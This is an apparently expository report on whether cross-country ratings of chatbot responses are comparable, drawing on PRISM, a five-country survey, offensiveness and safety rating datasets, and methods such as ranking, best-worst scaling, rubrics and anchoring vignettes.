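Raj estimated people's shifts and stretches from the PRISM dataset, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They collected it in late 2023 from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They asked each participant to have six conversations with chatbots: two about anything, two about something important to the participant and two about something on which people in their community disagree. Participants wrote their own prompts. Up to four of 21 language models answered the first prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100, which the participant never saw. Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good, because they wanted people to apply their own standards.

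PRISM's participants had to be fluent in English, and 99% of the text is in English, which rules out translation as a cause of regional differences. But its Chilean participants, for example, speak fluent English and do paid studies online, so they may want different things from a chatbot than other Chileans do. If English questionnaires make countries look more alike, as Harzing found with students, PRISM may also understate the differences between countries.

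The main regional result is that some models' ranks in particular regions differed from their overall ranks. Llama-7b was 7 places lower in Asia, mistral-7b was 7 places higher in Africa, and palm-2 was 4 places lower in the United States. Differences in how people use the scale are an unlikely explanation. Kirk and colleagues built the rankings from comparisons within each person's scores, which cancels any tendency to score everything higher or lower. How much of the slider people use has a small effect, because scores within five points of each other count as a tie, so people who use less of it record fewer wins. This could make a region's ranking less precise, but it would hardly move a model seven places.

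Chance is a more serious rival explanation. Only 60 participants were born in Asia outside the Middle East, with no more than nine from any one country. They had six conversations each, and four of the 21 models answered each first prompt, so each model received at most about 70 first-turn scores from them. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people, the ten best models became hard to tell apart. They also report each model's largest climb and largest fall, and the largest of many noisy figures tends to be exaggerated. The regional labels are also broad. Of the 118 participants born in Africa, 91 were from South Africa, and none of the 19 born in Nigeria still lived there.

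Differences in model rankings between countries may also reflect what people talked about. zephyr-7b did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in those where participants could choose any subject, and claude-2 did the reverse. Kirk and colleagues limited this problem by using equal numbers of each type of conversation, but subjects still varied within a type. For example, Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from any other region. If a model answers questions about abortion badly, it will rank lower in the United States even if Americans judge each answer the same way everyone else does.

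Comparing regions' average scores would be riskier than comparing their rankings, because an average includes the shift. Kirk and colleagues chose the slider because it records how strong a preference is and because scores can be turned into rankings but not the other way round. They acknowledge that scores are less comparable between people than rankings. In an appendix, they write that it might have been smarter to have participants rank the answers, collect both rankings and ratings, or ask how much money people would pay.

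*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, brought back 530 of the original participants two years later. Each one talked to four models, ranked them, rated them on a slider and named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription. The ranking shows whether a person's slider scores are in the right order, but not whether a wide gap between two scores reflects a strong preference or a habit of using the whole slider. The amount they would pay could help distinguish the two, although the same sum means more to a poorer person. The researchers designed the experiment to test personalised models, not to compare countries, and the 530 participants came from 52 countries, an average of only about ten per country.

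### The same four responses in five countries

Another way to make countries comparable is to have people in each one judge the same things. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched its country's population on age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose one of four responses to each. Professionals translated the prompts and responses from English. The researchers left a few prompts untranslated because they would make little sense abroad, including one about the SAT, an American university entrance test.

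The researchers picked three of the four responses by hand so that they differed in values. Two expressed opposite ends of a value dimension, and the third was balanced. The fourth was the default response of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. In 70% of the sets, the dimension was one of two that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had found in the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The second runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

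This design supports stronger comparisons than PRISM's free ratings. People chose among four responses instead of rating them on a scale, so a habit of rating high or keeping to the middle cannot affect the results. People in every country judged the same content, so differences between countries cannot come from some people asking harder questions or from the model writing worse in some languages. The samples also resemble the national populations much more closely than a group of English-speaking online workers does.

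The hand-picked responses also give people more to disagree about. When the researchers sampled four responses from a model in the usual way, on average 15% of the sets contained a traditional response and 30% a survival-oriented one. Asking a model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. PRISM's answers were sampled in the usual way. If people in two regions would rate a traditional response differently but almost never see one, their ratings will look alike.

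The survey found no difference between the five countries on the two dimensions, but wide variation within each country. The researchers suggest that the countries look alike because the prompts were everyday and non-political. The World Values Survey asks about God, abortion and national pride, on which countries differ a lot, but people rarely express views on such topics when they choose productivity tips. This explanation is plausible, and it is a reason to be cautious about predicting chatbot preferences from national values. However, both findings depend on how the researchers scored the choices.

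They gave 1 point for a secular-rational or self-expression response, 0.5 for a balanced one and 0 for a traditional or survival-oriented one, then averaged each person's points on each dimension. The main analysis ignored every choice of the default response. These choices made up a large and very uneven share of the data:

| Country | Share of choices that went to the default response |
|---|---|
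| United States | 61% |
| Italy | 53% |
| France | 51% |
| Brazil | 45% |
| India | 35% |

The researchers had a good reason to leave out the default response. It usually reflected self-expression or secular-rational values, so counting it would have given people two responses of that kind to choose from and only one of the opposite kind. But leaving it out removes the clearest difference between the countries. If the default always scored 1 and the other choices averaged 0.5 in both countries, the American average would be 0.81 and the Indian average 0.68. Without the default, both averages would be 0.5.

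Nobody knows why Indians chose the default so much less often. They may like its content less, or it may have lost more in translation than the other responses did. Some participants may also have clicked at random, which would bring the share closer to 25%. Random clicking alone is unlikely to explain the result, because if attentive people everywhere chose the default 61% of the time, 72% of the Indian answers would have to be random to produce 35%. Even moderate random clicking, though, would pull a country's value scores towards 0.5 and make the countries look more alike than they are.

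The variation within countries is also hard to interpret. If the value prompts were split evenly between the two dimensions, each participant saw about seven per dimension, and the average American's score on each dimension rests on about three choices after the default choices are removed. The researchers report that many people in each country fell clearly into each of the four quadrants formed by the two dimensions. But with three choices per dimension, 55% of people who chose at random among the three hand-picked responses would also land in one of the quadrants. The spread of scores shows that people chose different responses, but not how much of the difference comes from stable values.

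The value coding also assumes that a balanced response lies exactly halfway between the other two, that people chose responses for their values rather than their tone or usefulness, and that each response expresses the same values in every language. The researchers used their own labels to test how well the language model GPT-4o could judge which of two responses better expressed a given value. It agreed with the labels 80% to 91% of the time, at similar rates in all five languages. This suggests that the translators kept the broad meaning, but it doesn't show that Hindi readers find a response as traditional as English readers do. The Indian sample could offer a partial test of this, because half the participants read in Hindi and half in English. But they chose their language, so the two halves probably also differ in education and income.

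The researchers then collected a separate preference dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the same responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure how much people disagree. The dataset is less suitable than the survey for comparing countries. The annotators were hired workers, and even the balanced subsets, with 2,215 people in total, match the countries' populations only on age, gender and ethnicity. Annotators also wrote their own prompts after the first one, so their later judgements concern different conversations.

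### Ratings of offensive and unsafe text

For the main study of offensiveness, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023), Davani, Díaz and colleagues recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, which they grouped into eight regions. Each person rated 40 social media comments, including five attention checks, on a five-point scale from 0 ("not offensive at all") to 4 ("extremely offensive"). At least three people from every region rated each of the 4,554 comments. The comments were in English, and participants had to report that they read and wrote English well.

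The average rating was 1.19 in the Arab region and 1.13 in Latin America, but only 0.80 in Oceania and in the region that includes China, Japan and Korea. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. The differences remained when Davani and colleagues accounted for age, gender or socio-economic status, one at a time. But differences between regions explained only 0.7% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9% for differences between countries and 39.5% for differences between individuals.

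The Chinese ratings were unusually low, averaging less than 0.6. Davani and colleagues suggest that norms about language may explain this, but the sample may also explain it, since more than two thirds of the Chinese participants were between 30 and 50, compared with less than half in every other country. The regional differences remained without the Chinese ratings.

A later analysis combined several such datasets. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched for safety datasets that record both raters' demographics and their countries. Out of 1,062 candidates, they found eight, including PRISM and the offensiveness data. They assigned raters to cultural zones, such as Latin America or Orthodox Europe, using the same two value dimensions as the five-country survey. Then they fitted a multilevel model, which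 estimates how much of the variation comes from items, from individual raters and from groups of raters:

rating = average + demographics + zone + rater + item + noise

The demographics are age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. The model also has a term for how high each rater rates in general and a term for how high people rate each item. Saakyan and colleagues compared this model with one without a zone term. The table shows how much adding the zone reduced the unexplained differences between raters.

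| Dataset | What people rated | Reduction | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in generated images | 18.5% | Yes |
| DICES-990 | Safety of chatbot conversations | 6.5% | Yes |
| D3 (the offensiveness data) | Offensiveness of comments | 4.8% | Yes |
| Severity | Severity of harmful topics | 3.2% | Yes |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 2.1% | No |
| CREHate | Toxicity of posts | 1.1% | Yes |
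| PRISM | Safety of chatbot conversations | 1.1% | Yes |
| DIVE | Safety of generated images | −0.3% | No |

The average is 4.6%, but it falls to 2.7% without CulturalFrames, in which raters from each culture judged their own set of images. Differences between the images may therefore explain part of what looks like an effect of culture. These percentages are shares of the differences between raters, not of all the variation in ratings. In the offensiveness data, differences between raters, countries and regions together make up about 43% of the variation, so the 4.8% comes to roughly 2% of the total. A share this small can still matter in a large sample, as it can with response styles, but a small bias could produce the whole effect.

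### Could scale use produce the cultural effect?

The zone term could reflect rating habits rather than real differences in how offensive people find the comments, because it is a constant that the model adds to every rating by people from that zone. The constant is the same whether people there mark half a point higher out of habit (a difference in the shift *a*) or find every comment half a point more offensive. Controlling for age, gender and ethnicity helps only to the extent that these explain the habit.

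Even a weak response habit could produce the regional gap in Davani and colleagues' data, where the highest and lowest regions differ by 0.39 of a point on a five-point scale. But the best-known response styles don't fit every part of the pattern. Harzing's Chinese respondents often chose the middle of the scale. Most averages on the offensiveness scale are close to 1, so choosing the middle rating of 2 more often would raise China's average, but China's average was the lowest of all.

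Davani and colleagues' experiment partly tests scale use. Half of the participants received a definition of "extremely offensive" language, which should bring their highest thresholds closer together. The regional differences were somewhat smaller with the definition (*F* = 15.22) than without it (*F* = 18.95) but remained significant, so different readings of the top label probably explain some of the gap but not most of it. However, defining one label does little to align the thresholds lower on the scale, where most of the ratings were.

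Davani and colleagues also tested whether people's moral concerns explained the regional differences. Participants filled in a questionnaire about six kinds of moral value, and two of them, care (avoiding harm to others) and purity (avoiding contamination and degradation), partly accounted for the differences. Someone who scored a point higher on care than their country's average rated comments 0.14 higher for offensiveness. This link may reflect real moral views, or it may arise because the moral scores are also self-ratings, so a person who marks everything high will score high on both care and offensiveness. However, a general habit of marking high should have raised all six moral scores, and the researchers found a significant role for only two.

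The best evidence that groups differ in more than scale use would be items on which their order reverses. A group that merely marks higher should have the higher average on every item. Saakyan and colleagues come close to this test with what they call culturally sensitive items. They divided countries into the four quadrants formed by the two value dimensions and looked for items that a majority in exactly one quadrant probably considered unsafe. One was a comment attacking the Roman Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from secular, self-expression countries found it harmful, but all five from traditional, self-expression countries did.

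About 10% of the items in most datasets were culturally sensitive by this definition. The offensiveness data had 485 such items. Only raters from traditional, survival-oriented countries objected to 289 of them, as one would expect if these raters were simply stricter or used higher numbers. For most scales, Saakyan and colleagues also counted any rating above 0 as "unsafe", so a group that rarely gives a 0 will flag more items whatever it thinks of them. But only raters from secular, self-expression countries objected to another 126, so a single difference in strictness cannot explain both groups of items.

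Some of these reversals must be due to chance, because a quadrant needed only three raters to count. An item qualifies if, for example, two of three raters in one quadrant call it unsafe and none of three in another do. If a third of people everywhere find an item unsafe, then with two quadrants of three raters each, it would qualify 19% of the time even though the quadrants don't differ. Chance matters less for most items because they had more raters. Still, the rate of culturally sensitive items falls from 10% to about 3% under a stricter cut-off. Groups probably do judge some items differently, but 10% is likely an overestimate.

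### Why agreement within a language is not enough

Developers often check the quality of their ratings with inter-annotator agreement, which measures how far annotators of the same item give the same rating. High agreement shows that the annotators in a language apply a common standard. It doesn't show that annotators in another language apply the same one. In this invented example, two French speakers and two Hindi speakers rate three responses that all four feel the same about:

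| Language | First annotator | Second annotator | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 1 |
| Hindi | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 1 |

Agreement is perfect in both languages, yet every Hindi rating is a point higher. The formula for alpha shows why the statistic misses this:

alpha = 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub> / *D*<sub>e</sub>

For ratings on a numerical scale, *D*<sub>o</sub> is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same response, and *D*<sub>e</sub> is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the set. Adding a point to every Hindi rating changes neither. Doubling the distances between ratings multiplies both by four, so their ratio stays the same. Alpha calculated within one language therefore does not detect a shift or stretch that affects all of its ratings, and these are the differences that make two languages' ratings incomparable.

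Pooling all four annotators' ratings lowers alpha to 0.67. The ratings can be pooled only because the annotators rated the same three responses. When each language has its own responses, ratings cannot be pooled across languages, so agreement figures for a dataset such as MENLO describe consistency within each language variety. Saakyan and colleagues note that three of the eight studies they reviewed used agreement-based methods, which can show that members of a group agree more with each other than with outsiders. Both that pattern and a lower pooled alpha can result from different opinions or from different use of the rating scale.

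Efforts to raise agreement can make the problem harder to notice. If a French team and a Hindi team each discuss their disagreements until their own members rate alike, both will have a high alpha. But the two teams may have settled on different ideas of what deserves a 4, and the discussions will have removed the individual variation that might have made a researcher suspicious.

### Which explanations each design rules out

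The table lists the main explanations other than a real difference in preferences or judgements. For PRISM, the table refers to the model rankings, not to average scores.

| Study | Translation | Scale use | Different sorts of people | Different questions or responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, PRISM | Ruled out, as nearly all text is in English | Mostly ruled out by comparing scores within each person | Not ruled out; small regional samples of fluent English speakers | Not ruled out; people wrote their own prompts |
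| *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, survey | Reduced by professional translators | Ruled out, as there is no rating scale | Mostly ruled out by nationally representative samples | Ruled out, apart from changes in translation |
| Davani and colleagues | Ruled out, as all comments are in English | Not ruled out | Partly ruled out by quotas and controls for age, gender and status | Ruled out, as every region rated the same comments |
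| Saakyan and colleagues | Depends on the dataset | Not ruled out for the zone effect; reversals on single items are some evidence against it | Partly ruled out by controls for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity | Ruled out only where zones rated the same items, so not in CulturalFrames or PRISM |

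## Rating formats, rubrics and shared anchors that make ratings more comparable

The five-country survey could rule out differences in scale use because its participants did not use one. Other researchers can also ask only for choices or rankings. Or they can keep a scale and try to get people to use it the same way by adding more points, improving the labels, providing a written rubric or having everyone rate the same examples. None of these measures removes every distortion, and some also remove information that researchers may want.

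### Ranking instead of rating

To rank responses, an annotator puts them in order of quality, so a pairwise comparison is a ranking of two. Like a plain choice, the ranking format itself rules out acquiescence, extreme responding and midpoint responding. Evidence is still needed on whether rankings show differences between countries more accurately.

In *Rating versus ranking*, Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues (2009) asked MBA students in 20 countries to rate how important job features, such as autonomy or high earnings, were to them on a seven-point scale. The students also read short management problems and ranked the best three of seven solutions to each. In one problem, a manager's superior describes a product incorrectly in front of clients. The solutions include correcting him politely and doing nothing, so that he doesn't lose face.

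The researchers then grouped the countries by how similar their answers were. The rankings put the United States, Canada, Ireland and the United Kingdom in one tight group, as earlier research on culture had done, but the ratings scattered them. Ireland and Canada were closest to the United States in the rankings, while Malaysia, Greece and Thailand were closest in the ratings. Harzing and colleagues think the ratings mainly grouped countries by response style, since Americans give high ratings more readily than northern and western Europeans do.

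That is plausible, but the students ranked and rated different things. Americans might want much the same things from a job as Malaysians do, but handle a boss who is wrong the way the Irish do. Harzing and colleagues acknowledge this problem. A repeat of the study could solve it by having half the students rank the job features.

The researchers also tested whether ranking protects against the effect of answering in English. Within each country, they randomly assigned people English or native-language questionnaires. Countries differed less when people answered in English, whatever the format. The statistic measuring these differences was 46% lower on a five-point scale in an earlier survey, 32% lower on the seven-point scale and 31% lower in the rankings. By this measure, ranking did no better than the seven-point scale. The researchers favour ranking because the drop was significant for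 only 25% of the ranked solutions, compared with 69% of the items on the seven-point scale. However, they used a different statistical test for the rankings, so the two percentages are hard to compare.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found no sign that people make comparisons more consistently than they give ratings, which is another common argument for comparisons. In their study, 33 computer science students rated chatbot responses from 1 to 5 and, at another time, compared the same responses in 720 pairs. Weighted kappa was .48 for the ratings and .43 for the comparisons with stated strength. When the researchers looked only at which response was better, kappa was .40 for the comparisons and .38 for preferences inferred from the ratings. The same student gave the same verdict in both formats only 60% of the time, counting "no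 preference" as a verdict. The case for comparisons in cross-country work therefore rests on the scale habits they remove.

### Best-worst scaling

Comparing every response with every other soon becomes impractical, because 100 responses make 4,950 pairs. Best-worst scaling needs fewer judgements. The annotator sees several responses at a time, typically four, and picks the best and the worst. If an annotator picks A as best and D as worst, A beats the other three, and B and C both beat D. Those two choices give the order of five of the six pairs, all except B and C.

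An item's score is the share of times annotators picked it as best minus the share of times they picked it as worst, so it runs from −1 to 1. In this invented example, ten annotators judge the same four responses:

| Response | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0.2 |
| C | 1 | 2 | −0.1 |
| D | 0 | 7 | −0.7 |

In a real study, each response appears in several different sets, which puts all the responses on one scale.

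The standard evidence for best-worst scaling is an experiment on single words and short phrases that predates chatbots. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had people judge how positive or negative 3,207 English terms were, both on a nine-point scale and by best-worst choices. They repeatedly split each method's annotations into random halves and checked how similarly the two halves ranked the terms. The correlation was .98 for best-worst scaling and .95 for the rating scale. The gap was much larger for positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlation was .79 for best-worst scaling and .17 for the rating scale. People who rated the same term twice on the nine-point scale gave it a different rating 37% of the time.

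Best-worst scaling reached a correlation of .95 with 30% as many annotations as the rating scale needed. But each annotation covered four terms, so annotators read each term about 12 times for best-worst scaling and 10 times for the rating scale. This hardly matters for single words, which take little time to read. The responses in MENLO, the dataset in 47 language varieties, average 692 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so a set of four would total nearly 2,800. For text of that length, best-worst scaling would probably save little or no work.

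All of Kiritchenko and Mohammad's annotators were native English speakers in the United States, so the experiment doesn't show how the method works across languages. In principle, the method removes the same rating habits as any other ranking. As with plain choices, careless answers and disagreement within a group make preferences look weaker, so a country with scores between −0.3 and 0.3 doesn't necessarily have milder preferences than one with scores between −0.7 and 0.7.

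An unfamiliar format can also create a difference between groups. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Instrument Bias* describes a 1979 study in which British and Zambian children copied patterns. The British children did better with pencil and paper, and the Zambian children did better with iron wire, which they often used to make models. Online shoppers know star ratings but not best-worst sets, so a few practice rounds with the sets would be worthwhile.

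### When every response is bad

The main objection to choices and rankings is that they don't record how good the responses are. The scores in the example add up to zero, as they always will, because every set has one best and one worst response. If all responses appear equally often, a country's average score is zero whether its annotators love the responses or find them useless. A developer who collected only choices in Amharic could learn which of two models Amharic speakers prefer without learning that both are too poor to release.

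Choices also don't record how strong a preference is, so 60% support for a model looks the same in a country where people hardly notice the difference and in one where they find the losing model offensive.

A developer could add a question such as "Is the better response good enough to use?" This would show that both Amharic models are poor, but annotators in different countries may set different standards for "good enough", which would bring back the shift that the choice had removed. Harzing and colleagues recommend a procedure from marketing research in which people first pick the most and least important items in a list and then rate all of them. Earlier studies found that this made people use more of the scale and cluster their ratings less at one end. Because people still give ratings, the procedure reduces the effect of response styles but doesn't eliminate it.

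Another solution is to add a response of known quality to every set. If annotators keep choosing an old, mediocre response over those from both new models, this shows that the new models are bad without using a rating scale. Comparisons between countries then work only if people in both countries see the added response as equally mediocre.

Developers who only want to know which model people prefer in each country can ignore all of this and ask raters for a plain choice, which is the safest format. Those who want to know where a model is good enough, or where it needs the most work, still have to collect some kind of absolute rating.

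### More points on the scale

A person with a fairly strong opinion may choose 5 on a five-point scale because 4 seems too weak. On a seven-point scale, the same person can choose 6, and someone with a mild opinion can choose 3 or 5 instead of the midpoint, 4. Longer scales should therefore reduce extreme and midpoint responding, but they give people who tend to agree no reason to agree less.

Hui and Triandis (1989), in *Effects of Culture and Response Format on Extreme Response Style*, gave Hispanic and non-Hispanic participants a questionnaire that used either a five-point or a ten-point scale. According to the research firm MeasuringU, the participants were navy recruits rating their supervisors, and the Hispanic recruits were more than twice as likely to choose the ends of the scale when it had five points, but not when it had ten. Clarke's (2001) four-country study, *Extreme response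 style in cross-cultural research*, also found that extreme responding varied with both response format and culture.

Harzing and colleagues compared their seven-point ratings with five-point ratings that undergraduates in 16 of the same countries had given a few years earlier. The table includes the shares expected if people spread their answers evenly over the scale. The last three rows show the *F* statistic for differences between countries, which is higher when the differences are larger.

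| | Five points | Seven points |
|---|---|---|
| Middle answers | 21.2% | 13.2% |
| Middle answers if spread evenly | 20.0% | 14.3% |
| Answers at either end | 28.2% | 23.2% |
| Answers at either end if spread evenly | 40.0% | 28.6% |
| High answers minus low answers | 57.6 points | 56.9 points |
| Country differences in middle answers | 6.8 | 2.1 |
| Country differences in answers at the ends | 11.0 | 6.3 |
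| Country differences in high answers | 15.4 | 11.1 |

Extreme answers fell partly because the ends of the scale are two options out of seven instead of two out of five. Relative to an even spread of answers across the options, they became more common. The smaller differences between countries are better evidence for the longer scale, although the two surveys also differed in their participants and some of their questions. The tendency to give high answers hardly changed.

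Even when people give fewer extreme answers, they can still use the scale differently. The section on response styles described two annotators, with stretches of 1.6 and 0.6, who felt the same about a good response but gave it a 5 and a 4. If they rate it on a ten-point scale instead, with thresholds every half unit from −2 to 2, they give it a 9 and a 7. Neither has used the end of the scale, so an index of extreme responding would show no difference between them. Yet their ratings are 22% of the scale's length apart, compared with 25% on the five-point scale.

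Another experiment on scale length had 20,000 respondents in ten countries. In *Lost in translation?*, Courtright and Pashupati report that the survey company Research Now assigned people to scales of 4, 5, 7 or 10 points for questions on topics such as materialism and advertising. The 7- and 10-point scales reduced extreme responding, midpoint responding and acquiescence. The article doesn't give figures for each length or report whether the countries became more alike in these habits, which is what matters for comparability. A habit could weaken by the same amount in Brazil and Japan without narrowing the gap between them.

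A longer scale can also make the answers worse. Revilla, Saris and Krosnick (2014), in *Choosing the Number of Categories in Agree–Disagree Scales*, found in four experiments that five categories gave better data than seven or eleven. They tested agree–disagree statements, not ratings of response quality, but their result is still a reason not to assume that more points are better.

Answers on sliders, which offer the most points, may also depend on the device. In a follow-up survey in the United States, Courtright and Pashupati found more extreme answers and fewer middle ones on mobile sliders. If annotators in one country mostly work on phones and those in another on laptops, the device could produce a gap that looks cultural. Researchers can require one type of device, or at least record which one each person used.

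### Labels of equal strength

Courtright and Pashupati found that labelling every point on a five-point scale reduced response styles compared with labelling only the ends. But each extra label has to be translated, and the translations can differ greatly in strength. Harzing and colleagues cite a study in which English speakers rated the strength of "good" at 74 and "very good" at 87, while Japanese speakers rated the equivalents at 91 and 101. Because the Japanese word for "good" was rated stronger than the English "very good", a Japanese annotator might choose a lower label than an English speaker for a response that both liked equally.

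Before collecting ratings, researchers can use the same kind of measurement to choose labels. They can ask people in each country to put a number on the strength of several candidates, then pick words that match in strength instead of the closest dictionary translations. This takes little work, since each language needs only a handful of labels. The weakness is that people in different countries may also use the numerical scale differently.

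The meaning of a scale's endpoints can also affect how extreme the ratings are. Harzing's *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* summarises a later study in which Chinese, Australian and German participants gave more extreme answers on a scale between two opposites ("Australian" and "Chinese") than on one from low to high performance. A scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better" also runs between opposites, so it may produce more extreme answers than a scale from 1 to 5 for a single response, though Harzing's summary doesn't cover chatbot ratings.

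### Rubrics and the question of whose standard they contain

A rubric describes what a response must be like to earn each rating. If it works, annotators everywhere place their thresholds between ratings at the same points, which removes differences in strictness and in how people read the labels. A rubric can also tell annotators what to judge, so that "helpful" means the same to someone who would otherwise have looked for information as to someone who would have looked for sympathy.

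In MENLO, Whitehouse and colleagues divide response quality into four dimensions: fluency, tone, localized tone (whether the response suits the local culture) and localized factuality (whether it is correct and complete for the local context). Raters score each dimension from 1 ("major failure") to 5 ("excellent"), using criteria that vary by question type. For localized factuality, a response with obvious factual errors gets a 1, and one with no obvious errors but some misleading claims gets a 3. A 5 requires complete accuracy and enough depth to interest a local resident.

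Agreement was high, with Krippendorff's alpha averaging 0.84 overall and from 0.79 to 0.85 for individual language varieties. For comparison, Whitehouse and colleagues list an inter-annotator agreement of 0.54 for Pariksha, a dataset in ten Indian languages with ratings from 0 to 2, but they do not say which statistic this is.

Several things besides the rubrics could explain the difference. The two figures may not be the same statistic. Alpha also depends partly on how much the rated responses differ in quality. MENLO's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.20, so the average squared difference between any two of them is about 2.9. An alpha of 0.84 therefore means an average squared disagreement of about 0.46 between annotators of the same response. If the responses had been more alike, with an average squared difference between ratings of 1 instead of 2.9, the same disagreement would have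 given an alpha of 0.54. Whitehouse and colleagues also screened out unreliable annotators and had one or two experts per language give the others feedback, which would raise agreement under almost any rubric.

In their pilot study, 75% of pairs of ratings for localized tone in five languages were within a point of each other. In the final dataset, the figure for these languages rose to 84%, although it fell from 79% to 71% in Italian. The team had revised the prompts, guidelines and annotation tool together, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the rubrics. The paper's only comparison of ratings with and without rubrics used language models as judges.

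As the last section explained, even an alpha of 1 within each language wouldn't show that the languages share a standard. The offensiveness study by Davani and colleagues comes closest to testing whether they do. In that study, a written definition of one label made regional differences somewhat smaller but left most of them in place. A full rubric might do more, since it defines every rating.

A more serious concern is that a rubric may replace annotators' standards with its author's instead of making them comparable. MENLO's rubric for fluency reserves the top rating for text that conveys ideas "directly, without redundancy or verbosity". In a culture where polite letters lead up to a request slowly, native speakers may find such directness abrupt. One of its rubrics for tone rewards follow-up questions, which some users will find engaging and others intrusive. Annotators from different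 countries who follow these criteria will agree with each other, but partly because they have set aside their own preferences.

Other criteria leave the decision to the annotator. The formality rubric gives its top rating to a response whose tone is perfectly suited to the context, and a Korean annotator will judge this by Korean norms. This respects local standards but does little to align the groups' ratings, because Korean annotators may still be stricter about politeness than Brazilian annotators. A criterion precise enough to align two countries' thresholds will usually contain a standard that annotators in one of them might reject.

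This is hardly a problem for factual accuracy, since a wrong date is wrong everywhere. For tone and style, whether to use a detailed rubric depends on what the ratings are for. A developer checking whether a model meets a published standard should use one, but a developer trying to find out what people want should not, which is why Kirk and colleagues gave PRISM's participants no guidelines.

Researchers can test whether a rubric moves annotators' rating thresholds or changes what they judge. Annotators in several countries would rate the same responses, half with the rubric and half without it, and researchers would compare the order of the responses as well as the ratings. If the rubric only moves thresholds, the ratings change but each country prefers the same responses with or without it. If it changes which responses win, it has changed what people judge, and a narrower gap between countries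 would then be partly due to the choices of the rubric's authors.

### Anchoring vignettes

Anchoring vignettes measure differences in how people use a rating scale, whereas a rubric is meant to prevent those differences. Gary King and colleagues proposed the method for surveys in 2004. Respondents rate themselves and a few hypothetical people from short descriptions. Since everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in how respondents rate the hypothetical people should reflect differences in scale use.

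For preference ratings, the vignettes would be fixed responses of different quality, and annotators would rate them along with the responses under study. The simplest correction, known as nonparametric recoding, replaces each rating with its position relative to the same annotator's ratings of the vignettes. With one weak and one good vignette, there are five positions:

1. Below the weak vignette
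2. Equal to the weak vignette
3. Between the two
4. Equal to the good vignette
5. Above the good vignette

In this invented example, a French and a Hindi annotator rate both vignettes and two responses, X and Y, from 1 to 5:

| Annotator | Weak vignette | Good vignette | X | Y | X recoded | Y recoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Hindi | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

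In the original ratings, the Hindi annotator seems to like X more than the French annotator does, and they seem to like Y equally. The vignettes show that the Hindi annotator rates everything a point higher. After recoding, their ratings of X are equal and the French annotator's rating of Y is higher.

The recoding uses only the order of each person's ratings, so it can correct for a shift, a stretch and uneven thresholds without estimating any of them. It also adds little work. MENLO has about 42 annotations per annotator, so having each annotator rate three vignettes would have increased the number of annotations by roughly 7%.

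A coarse scale can make the recoding fail, however. The two groups from the first section feel the same about everything but use the scale differently. If the vignettes have felt qualities of −1 and 1, Group 1 rates them 2 and 4, and rates a response with a felt quality of 0 between them, at 3. Group 2 rates the vignettes 3 and 4 and the same response 4. The recoded values are 3 for Group 1 and 4 for Group 2, so Group 2 still seems to like the response more. An annotator who rates both vignettes and the response 3 is even harder to place, because the response could belong anywhere from position 2 to position 4. Vignettes therefore work worst for people who use only a small part of the scale, and work better with finer scales.

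The method also rests on two assumptions. One is response consistency, which means that people use the scale the same way for the vignettes as for whatever else they rate. This can fail in surveys because people may judge themselves more kindly than a stranger described in a vignette. It is easier to achieve with chatbot responses, since the vignettes are responses too. If researchers mix them in with the others without pointing them out, annotators have no reason to treat them differently.

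Vignette equivalence means that people in every group see each vignette as having the same quality, which is much harder to achieve with preferences. Assuming it holds is like assuming that a questionnaire item works identically in every country. If the Hindi annotator rated the vignettes higher because they read better in Hindi, or because they suit Hindi speakers' tastes, the original ratings were right and the recoding introduced an error. Researchers can detect some failures by checking whether one group often ranks the vignettes in a different order, but they can't detect when a group likes all of them more.

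The vignettes should therefore leave little room for taste. Suppose a user asks how long hard-boiled eggs keep in the fridge. A weak response explains how to boil an egg. A middling one gives only the right answer, about a week. A good one adds how to store the eggs and how to tell if one has spoiled. All three should have the same tone and level of formality, and native speakers should check each translation. People nearly everywhere would put these responses in the same order, though some may prefer the short answer to the long one.

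Ratings of factual vignettes, such as ones about eggs, might not show how strictly someone rates advice about a family quarrel, where tact matters more. But ratings of a vignette about a family quarrel would also reflect the differences in taste that the researchers want to measure. The best compromise may be to use factual vignettes and trust the correction for strictness mainly for factual responses.

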